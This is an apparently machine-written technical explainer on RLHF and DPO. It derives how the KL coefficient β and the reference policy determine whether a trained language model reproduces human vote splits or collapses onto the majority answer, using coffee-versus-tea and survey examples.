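# How the KL coefficient decides whether RLHF matches or collapses preference proportions

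## From split votes to a reward and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the model it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift, and the KL coefficient, usually written β, sets the weight of the penalty.

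People often disagree about which answer is better. If 70% of them prefer one answer and 30% the other, a trained model might give the two answers in roughly those proportions, or it might give the popular one nearly every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the first outcome "preference matching" and the extreme form of the second "preference collapse". The outcome that the training objective favors depends on the KL coefficient β and the starting model. For an idealized version of RLHF, we can derive this dependence exactly from a reward that reflects the split in the vote and a KL penalty.

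### The stages of training

A prompt, $x$, is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response, $y$, is the whole text the model returns. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, a policy. If a thousand people send the same prompt, $\pi$ determines about how many get each answer, and the policy matches the vote if those proportions are the same as the vote's.

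The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts (supervised fine-tuning). For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model (the policy) to raise the scores.

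Divided votes are normal in this kind of data. Two contractors picked the same response 72.6% of the time. Two people drawn at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ when a share $p$ of the population prefers one side, so if every comparison had been equally contested, that rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16. Real comparisons vary, and some must have been much closer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that asked for the best of four responses. Even the researchers themselves agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

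### Turning a vote into a reward

Xiao and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a drink suggestion. Answer A recommends coffee and answer B recommends tea. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, so the odds of preferring A to B are 7/3.

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches, links such votes to rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

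Dividing this probability by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)} = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The log-odds of the vote equal the difference in reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards this way for Atari games and simulated robots. They compared these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

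Nobody hands the reward model the log-odds, though. Its training data are individual choices, and training lowers the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over them, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the choices. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between A and B, and $p$ for the share of votes that went to A. The average loss on this pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

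and its derivative is simply $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. The loss falls while the predicted share for A is below the actual share, and rises once it is above. It therefore has a single minimum, where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the 70/30 vote the gap is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85.

Estimating the gap accurately takes many votes on the same pair. With only a hundred voters, sampling error alone could put the fitted gap anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.3. A unanimous vote has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Real datasets rarely have even a few votes per pair. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent 5% of their queries to five labelers to measure agreement. For most pairs, the reward model can therefore only estimate the split from choices on similar prompts and responses, and the estimate may be poor.

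The figure of 0.85 also depends on using the plain Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same 70/30 vote implies a gap of about 0.96, because some of the votes for B are attributed to random answering.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the implied vote, because only differences enter the formula. Ouyang's team used this to shift the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the implied vote. If the gap doubles to 1.69, the implied odds go from 7/3 to 49/9, and the implied vote from 70% to 84%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the Bradley–Terry reward "scale-free" because only differences matter. That makes the zero point arbitrary, but the scale still matters because the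 size of the gap encodes the vote split.

The reward gap is the same whether 70% of people always want coffee and 30% always want tea, or everyone picks coffee seven times in ten, because both populations produce the same votes. The difference probably matters to anyone deciding whether a model *ought* to reproduce the split, but it can't be recovered from pooled comparisons of a single pair.

### More than two responses

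A language model chooses among a vast number of responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to that case by giving each response a share proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

With two responses, this formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A full ranking comes from picking the best response, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Ziegler's team fitted their rewards by applying the one-choice formula directly to picks from four options. Ouyang's team split each ranking into all its pairs (6 to 36) and used the pairwise loss.

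*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains an example with three responses. The second beats the first in 9 comparisons out of 10, and the third beats the first in 2 out of 3. Rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ reproduce both results. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 9 and 2, so the second response must beat the third 9 times in 11, and the Plackett–Luce shares are 1/12, 9/12 and 2/12. A policy that gave the three responses in these proportions would be preference matching.

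The rule that odds multiply is a substantive assumption about people's preferences. If a population prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, no set of rewards fits, and training settles on a compromise. Another assumption is that the ratio between two responses' shares stays the same whatever other responses are available, which fits language poorly. Suppose a third response, A′, recommends coffee in slightly different words and earns the same reward as A. The shares are now in the ratio 7 to 7 to 3, and coffee's total has risen from 70% to 82% even though nobody has changed their mind. Matching in the Plackett–Luce sense applies to responses, so an opinion's share depends partly on how many ways there are to phrase it.

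### The penalty and the full objective

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

It is zero when one response has all the probability and highest when all responses are equally likely. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

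The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value.

Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that if the reference spreads its probability evenly over $k$ responses, the KL divergence equals $\log k - H(\pi)$. Penalizing the divergence is then the same as rewarding the entropy $H(\pi)$.

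RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same run. Nobody can sum over every possible response to compute the KL divergence exactly, so programmers sample responses from the policy and estimate it by adding up the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token.

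The coffee-and-tea example shows how the reward and the KL penalty oppose each other. We set the reward to 0.85 for A and 0 for B, and assume the reference model gives each answer half the time.

| Policy's share for A | Expected reward | KL divergence from 50/50 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0 |

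Expected reward rises linearly with the probability of the majority's answer, so with no penalty the best policy never mentions tea. The divergence rises faster as that probability grows. Going from 50% to 70% adds 0.17 to the reward and 0.08 to the divergence, while going from 90% to 100% adds half as much reward and about four times as much divergence. β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

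### What the penalty was for

The penalty came from control theory. In the 2000s Kappen and Todorov studied problems, now grouped under the name KL control, in which an agent pays a cost for departing from some default behavior. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, carried the idea over to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, with a KL penalty for leaving the original network behind. Hand-written rewards are incomplete, they reasoned, and training on them should correct particular faults without overwriting what the network had learned from data. They also wanted varied output. (Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and leaves the divergence unweighted. Multiplying through by $c$ shows that $c$ is β.)

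Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots and split the penalty into two terms. The first favors text with high probability under the pretrained model, which keeps replies realistic. The second is an entropy term, which they valued because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few dull, repeated replies.

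In the same year, Ziegler's team applied the penalty to GPT-2, a large pretrained language model. They too listed the entropy bonus among its purposes. They also wanted to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was valid, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent because their labelers judged only style. They used β to control how far the policy moved from the original model. In some runs, an automatic controller raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, so β had no fixed relation to the labelers' votes.

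By 2022 the stated purpose of the penalty had narrowed to one that Ouyang and colleagues gave, limiting over-optimization of the reward model. Over-optimization happens when training finds responses that score well because of errors in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives that reason.

None of this work gives preserving vote shares as a reason for the KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they wanted the penalty to deter the policy "from collapsing to a single mode." That aim is weaker than matching vote shares, since a policy that says coffee 95% of the time and tea 5% also avoids collapsing to a single mode. For their final human evaluations, they ran every model at temperature zero, which always takes the most probable next token, so the proportions the policy had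 learned did not show in the summaries people judged. Ouyang's team left to future work the question of how their models behave on inputs where people disagree.

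## The optimal policy and the power it puts on the odds

In the coffee-and-tea example, we compared four policies by their expected reward and their KL divergence from a 50/50 reference. Choosing β lets us combine the two into a single score. At β = 1, the policy that recommends coffee 70% of the time scores highest of the four, at 0.51, ahead of the 50% policy (0.42), the 90% policy (0.39) and the policy that always recommends coffee (0.15). At β = 0.1, always recommending coffee scores highest of the four, at 0.78.

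So at β = 1 the winning policy has the same split as the vote, and at β = 0.1 it ignores the minority. A few lines of algebra give the best of all possible policies for any reward, reference and positive β, and show that this pattern doesn't depend on the four policies we picked.

### Deriving the optimum

Since the objective treats each prompt separately, we can fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. We want the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

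$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The derivation in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the whole objective, reward included, as one KL divergence. It then relies only on Gibbs' inequality, by which a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

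Start by taking $-\beta$ outside the sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The term $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can go inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominators don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

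$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Writing the denominator as $Z\pi^*(y)$ splits off a constant, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ depends on the reward, the reference and β but not on the policy, so the policy affects only the first term. That term reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

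The derivation assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution and that $Z$ is finite. Dymetman points out that $Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. Physicists call $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. Kappen and Todorov's work on control led to the same form, and according to Dymetman, researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

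Calculus gives the same answer and makes it easier to see why the minority's response survives at all. The proof in *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's output, uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that at the optimum

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

has the same value for every response. We can read this quantity as the reward after the penalty. If coffee had a higher value than tea, shifting a little probability from tea to coffee would raise the objective. The shift would also make coffee's penalty larger and tea's smaller, and it would stop paying once the two values were equal. At β = 1 and a 70/30 policy, coffee's value is 0.85 − log(0.7/0.5), or 0.51. Tea's value is 0 − log(0.3/0.5), which is also 0.51. Tea earns no reward, but it gets a bonus for being rarer than it was in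 the reference.

If perfect RLHF training ends with one answer, it is because $\pi^*$ itself puts nearly all its probability on that answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that each gradient step on the RLHF objective is a step toward $\pi^*$ in KL divergence. Textbooks often call the KL divergence, taken in the direction RLHF uses, "mode-seeking", because a distribution that minimizes it tends to settle on one peak of its target and ignore the others. The paper shows that this intuition comes from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to cover both.

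### The odds rule

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Comparing two responses removes it. Dividing $\pi^*(A)$ by $\pi^*(B)$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}.$$

If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting it turns the exponential into a power:

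$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy's odds between any two responses equal the preference odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference odds. The number of other possible responses doesn't matter, because they affect only $Z$, which cancels in the ratio.

Several papers contain the rule in different notation. GX-Chen's team and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take logarithms, so that the policy's log-odds are the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap over β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state it for two outcomes as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. (For the other response, use $1-p$.)

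If the reference gives A and B equal probability, as in our example, the reference odds are 1 and the policy's odds are the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. The policy's odds match the preference odds only when β is 1 or the vote is tied, since odds of 1 stay 1 at any power. Real references rarely give A and B equal probability, and the next section covers the unequal case.

The value β = 1 is special because the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty then cancel out. Fitting the reward takes the logarithm of the odds. Optimizing the policy divides the reward by β and takes the exponential. When β = 1, the division changes nothing, so the exponential recovers the original odds. The same cancellation works for any number of responses. Xiao and colleagues show that with a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy is preference matching. They consider this version of RLHF impractical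 for language models because the number of possible responses is exponentially large.

But the cancellation happens only if the reward comes from the plain Bradley–Terry model. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, the reward gap for the 70/30 vote was 0.96, so at β = 1 the optimal policy recommends coffee 72% of the time. That share matches an estimate of the vote with the random answers removed.

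Matching the vote also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen's team derive the optimal policy for the reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. It gives each response probability $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the 70/30 vote, coffee gets 68% at β = 1, close to its 70% share. At β = 0.1 it gets 94%, compared with 99.98% under the usual penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove that among f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL, only the usual KL penalty matches the vote at β = 1 with a uniform reference.

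### How fast the majority grows

The table below applies the odds rule to four vote splits, using a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability. Each entry is the share of the policy's answers that match the majority's choice.

| Vote | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | ≈100% |
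| 70/30 | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | ≈100% |
| 80/20 | 66.7% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | ≈100% |

Halving β squares the odds. For the 70/30 vote, the odds are 7/3 at β = 1, 49/9 at β = 0.5, and 2401/81, or about 30 to 1, at β = 0.25. At β = 0.1, they are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1. If a thousand people asked for a drink suggestion at β = 0.1, we'd expect the model to suggest tea to none of them, though 300 would have preferred it.

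The example of the 80/20 vote at β = 0.1 comes from Slocum and colleagues. The majority's odds rise from 4 to 4¹⁰, a little over a million, so the model gives the minority's answer about once in a million tries. A coefficient of 0.1 is at the top of the range they report for RLHF and DPO in practice, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, because the optimum depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. A β of 1 reproduces the 80/20 split only when the rewards are in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model.

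When β is above 1, the policy instead underrepresents the majority. At β = 2 it takes the square root of the odds, so the 70% majority gets only 60% of the answers and the minority gets more than its share of the votes. This is still a failure to match, but people seldom complain about it, probably because nobody trains with a penalty that strong relative to the reward.

The closer the vote, the smaller β must be before the policy nearly abandons the minority answer. A 51/49 vote has odds of 1.04, and 1.04 to the tenth power is only about 1.5, so at β = 0.1 the policy still gives the minority answer 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that when people barely care which of two synonyms a writer uses, the optimal policy will still choose one of them nearly all the time. That is true of a 51/49 vote at β = 0.01, but not quite right at β = 0.1, where the vote has to reach about 57/43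 before the preferred word gets 95% of the uses.

We can also run the rule backwards. Write $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With an even-handed reference, the coefficient that turns a vote share $p$ into a policy share $q$ is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\mathrm{logit}(q)}.$$

A 60/40 vote becomes a 99/1 policy when β = 0.405/4.595, or about 0.088. As β decreases, an 80/20 vote reaches 99/1 much earlier, at 0.30, and a 51/49 vote only at 0.0087. The value of β at which collapse begins therefore depends on how the vote is split. A coefficient of 0.1 wipes out the minority on an 80/20 question but leaves it largely intact on a 51/49 one.

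The formula has no positive solution when $p$ and $q$ are on opposite sides of one half. If the reference policy favors neither response, changing β can enlarge or shrink a majority but can't reverse it.

Under the rewritten objective, a policy $\pi$ scores exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ below the optimum, which measures how strongly the objective favors these shares over others. At β = 1, a policy that always recommends coffee scores 0.36 below the optimum, a large loss when the whole reward gap is 0.85. At β = 0.1, it scores only 0.00002 below. The optimal policy still mentions tea occasionally, but the penalty for never mentioning it is so small that a little noise in the reward or the gradient could easily outweigh it. A policy that matched the vote would score 0.19 below the optimum at β = 0.1, so training would push it away from the vote.

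### Several answers at once

Slocum and colleagues open with an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income, and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs. They ask how a language model should answer the same question. Their multi-outcome result shows that, if preferences follow the Plackett–Luce model and the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy raises each option's share to the power 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1.

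At β = 0.5 we square the shares. The squares are 0.3025, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01, which sum to 0.375, so the minimum wage gets 0.3025/0.375, or about 81%.

| Option | β = 2 | β = 1 (the survey) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 39.2% | 55% | 80.7% | 99.996% |
| Education and training | 23.6% | 20% | 10.7% | 0.004% |
| Universal basic income | 20.5% | 15% | 6.0% | 0.0002% |
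| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 16.7% | 10% | 2.7% | 0.000004% |

Among the minority options, the less popular ones lose a larger fraction of their share. At β = 0.5, the second option loses about half its share and the fourth loses about three-quarters. The second option starts out twice as popular as the fourth, but at β = 0.1 it is about a thousand times as likely to appear.

The leading response doesn't need a majority to dominate. If the shares were 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, then at β = 0.1 the leading response would make up about 75% of the policy's answers, even though 70% of people had preferred something else. "Majority" is a slightly misleading word for what a low coefficient amplifies, because it amplifies whichever response has the highest reward, however small the lead.

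The model's answers can vary in wording while nearly all expressing the same opinion. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference over A, B and the reworded coffee answer A′, A and A′ each get about half the probability and tea again gets almost none.

The optimal policy preserves the reference odds between A and A′ only when their rewards are equal, and even a small difference can make one far more likely than the other. GX-Chen's team give the example of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a preference split of about 52.5% to 47.5%, which a survey of a few hundred people might not detect. At β = 0.001, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy is about 10⁴³ times as likely to give the higher-reward response.

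### Zero penalty and infinite penalty

As β falls toward zero, the power 1/β grows without limit and the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. At zero there is no penalty, and the best policy never gives the less popular answer, as in the coffee and tea example. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a 51/49 vote. The reward model scores the first response slightly higher, and maximizing the reward alone makes the language model give that response every time. A 99/1 vote would lead to the same policy.

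Any positive β, however small, rules out that outcome in principle. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states the general result that, with the KL penalty, the optimal policy can produce every response that the reference can, and the ratio between the two models' probabilities for any response stays within fixed bounds. The formula shows that if the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ from its value in the reference. These bounds are loose. In the coffee-and-tea example at β = 0.1, they allow a change by a factor of 4,784 in either direction, and tea's probability falls by a factor of about 2,400. A proof that the optimal policy stays random therefore doesn't guarantee that minority answers will appear in a reasonable number of samples.

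With no KL penalty, two responses that share the top reward can have any split between them, because every split earns the same reward. With any positive β, they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, since the reward terms cancel. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property to defend ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so the optimal policy favors one correct solution over another only as much as the base model did. This argument doesn't apply to divided opinions, where an exact tie in the fitted rewards would be a coincidence.

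As β grows, 1/β goes to zero, so the preference odds count for less and the policy approaches the reference. At β = 10, our 70/30 vote shifts a 50/50 reference only to 52/48.

### Direct preference optimization has the same optimum

Many developers now skip the reward model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. The power of 1/β still applies to the odds, even though DPO has no explicit KL penalty.

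DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and we can calculate that reward from the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term with $Z$. That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we take the difference between two rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the vote that a policy $\pi$ implies:

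$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the language model until these implied votes fit the real ones as well as possible. It uses the same loss that trains a reward model, which is minimized when the implied share equals the actual share $p$. At that minimum, the expression inside σ equals $\mathrm{logit}(p)$. Dividing by β and rearranging gives the odds rule again: the policy's log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus $\mathrm{logit}(p)/\beta$.

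In DPO, β scales the policy's log-odds to fit the votes. Suppose the reference policy favors neither answer and β = 0.1. To fit a 70/30 vote for coffee, the policy's log-odds times 0.1 must equal the vote's log-odds, which are 0.85. The policy's log-odds must therefore be 8.5, which means it recommends coffee 99.98% of the time. The implied reward fits the vote perfectly, but the answers people receive are nearly unanimous.

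Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, where $Z$ cancels in the same way. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) confirms that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Yang and colleagues dispute the equivalence of RLHF and DPO. They consider cases where the reference strongly favors the less popular answer. The optimal RLHF policy may still favor that answer, because the reward gap over β is too small to outweigh the reference. They argue that DPO optimizes a different objective in such cases, since its loss rewards any improvement on the reference, even one that leaves the less popular answer more likely. But in their own equations both methods have the same target, the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap over β, so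 if the RLHF target favors the less popular answer, the DPO target does too. Their objection is therefore a good criticism of the shared optimum, but it does little to show that the two methods have different optima.

Their paper also cites results on whether DPO reaches this optimum. Fisch and colleagues found that DPO can produce degenerate policies that give almost no probability even to the responses people preferred. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each comparison. A policy can get that ratio right while moving most of its probability to responses that nobody compared.

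### When the vote is unanimous

Everything so far assumed that at least a few people preferred B. If nobody did, the fitted reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then never gives B, however large β is, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. The change is gradual, with a given β restraining the policy less as votes become more lopsided. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, keeping the optimal policy at 60/40 takes a β of about 11 for a 99/1 vote and 17 for a 99.9/0.1 vote.

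If everyone in the population prefers A, a policy that never gives B matches their preferences exactly. But a small sample can be unanimous even when the population is not. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. With three voters, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With one voter, the sample is always unanimous, and most pairs in real datasets get only one. Fitting the objective separately to each such pair would eliminate the losing response every time, even when the single voter was in the minority.

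Standard RLHF softens this because it trains a reward model first. One network scores every response in the dataset, and developers regularize it, so it never reaches the infinite reward gaps that would fit the individual votes exactly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference, and that DPO loses the protection by skipping the reward model. The argument seems right to me, but a finite gap can still be large enough to produce extreme odds. With a gap of 3, which implies a 95/5 vote, the policy's odds are 20 to 1 at β = 1 and about 10 trillion to 1 at β = 0.1.

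Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with a reward between 0 and 1, the probability that people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. If the alternative is equally likely to be A or B, and a response is counted as beating its own copy half the time, the reward gap between A and B is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer A to B. Even a unanimous vote for A produces a gap of only 0.5. With that gap and a reference that gives A and B equal probability, the policy gives A 62% of the time at a coefficient of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1, so the coefficient again affects how strongly the policy favors A.

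In exchange, IPO loses the cancellation between the logarithm and the exponential. With a KL coefficient of 1, it turns the 70/30 vote into a 55/45 policy. Matching that vote requires a coefficient of about 0.24, while matching a 90/10 vote requires about 0.18, so no single coefficient reproduces the vote shares for every question.

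## How a skewed reference changes the result

A language model rarely starts out giving two answers equal probability. One trained on far more text about coffee than about tea might recommend coffee nine times in ten before preference training. The odds rule still applies, so the policy's odds are the preference odds to the power 1/β, times the reference odds. With the same 70/30 vote and β = 1, they come to 7/3 × 9, or 21 to 1. The optimal policy recommends coffee 95.5% of the time and tea 4.5%, although 30% of people prefer tea.

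Now suppose the reference model recommends coffee only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the odds of coffee over tea are 1/9 × 7/3, or 7 to 27, so the trained model recommends coffee 20.6% of the time. It still recommends tea about four times in five, even though most people prefer coffee and training has maximized the objective. Lowering β to 0.1 raises coffee's share to 99.8%.

Each entry below is the optimal policy's share for coffee, given the 70/30 vote.

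| Reference's share for coffee | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 39.6% | 50% | 70% | 92.7% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

With a large coefficient such as β = 2, the policy stays fairly close to its reference and so keeps much of the reference's skew. With a small one such as β = 0.1, the policy exaggerates the vote's majority and the reference hardly affects coffee's share, because the vote multiplies the odds by 4,784 and the reference changes them by a factor of at most 9. The 30% reference gives exactly 70% at β = 0.5, but only because two errors cancel: squaring the vote's odds gives 49/9, and the reference multiplies that by 3/7, which returns the odds to 7/3.

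The β = 1 column is easy to compute by hand, because Xiao and colleagues write this case as a product of shares. For the 10% reference, the products are 10 × 70 = 700 and 90 × 30 = 2,700, which are then rescaled to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the vote as the evidence. A reference that already matches the vote is therefore a bad starting point for matching it, because the vote counts twice and a 70% reference ends at 84.5%.

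### The coefficient that makes two answers equally likely

Write $\rho$ for the reference's share for coffee, $p$ for the vote share and $q$ for the policy's share. In log-odds, the rule is a sum:

$$\mathrm{logit}(q) = \mathrm{logit}(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}.$$

The policy gives both answers equally often when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

$$\beta_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{-\mathrm{logit}(\rho)}.$$

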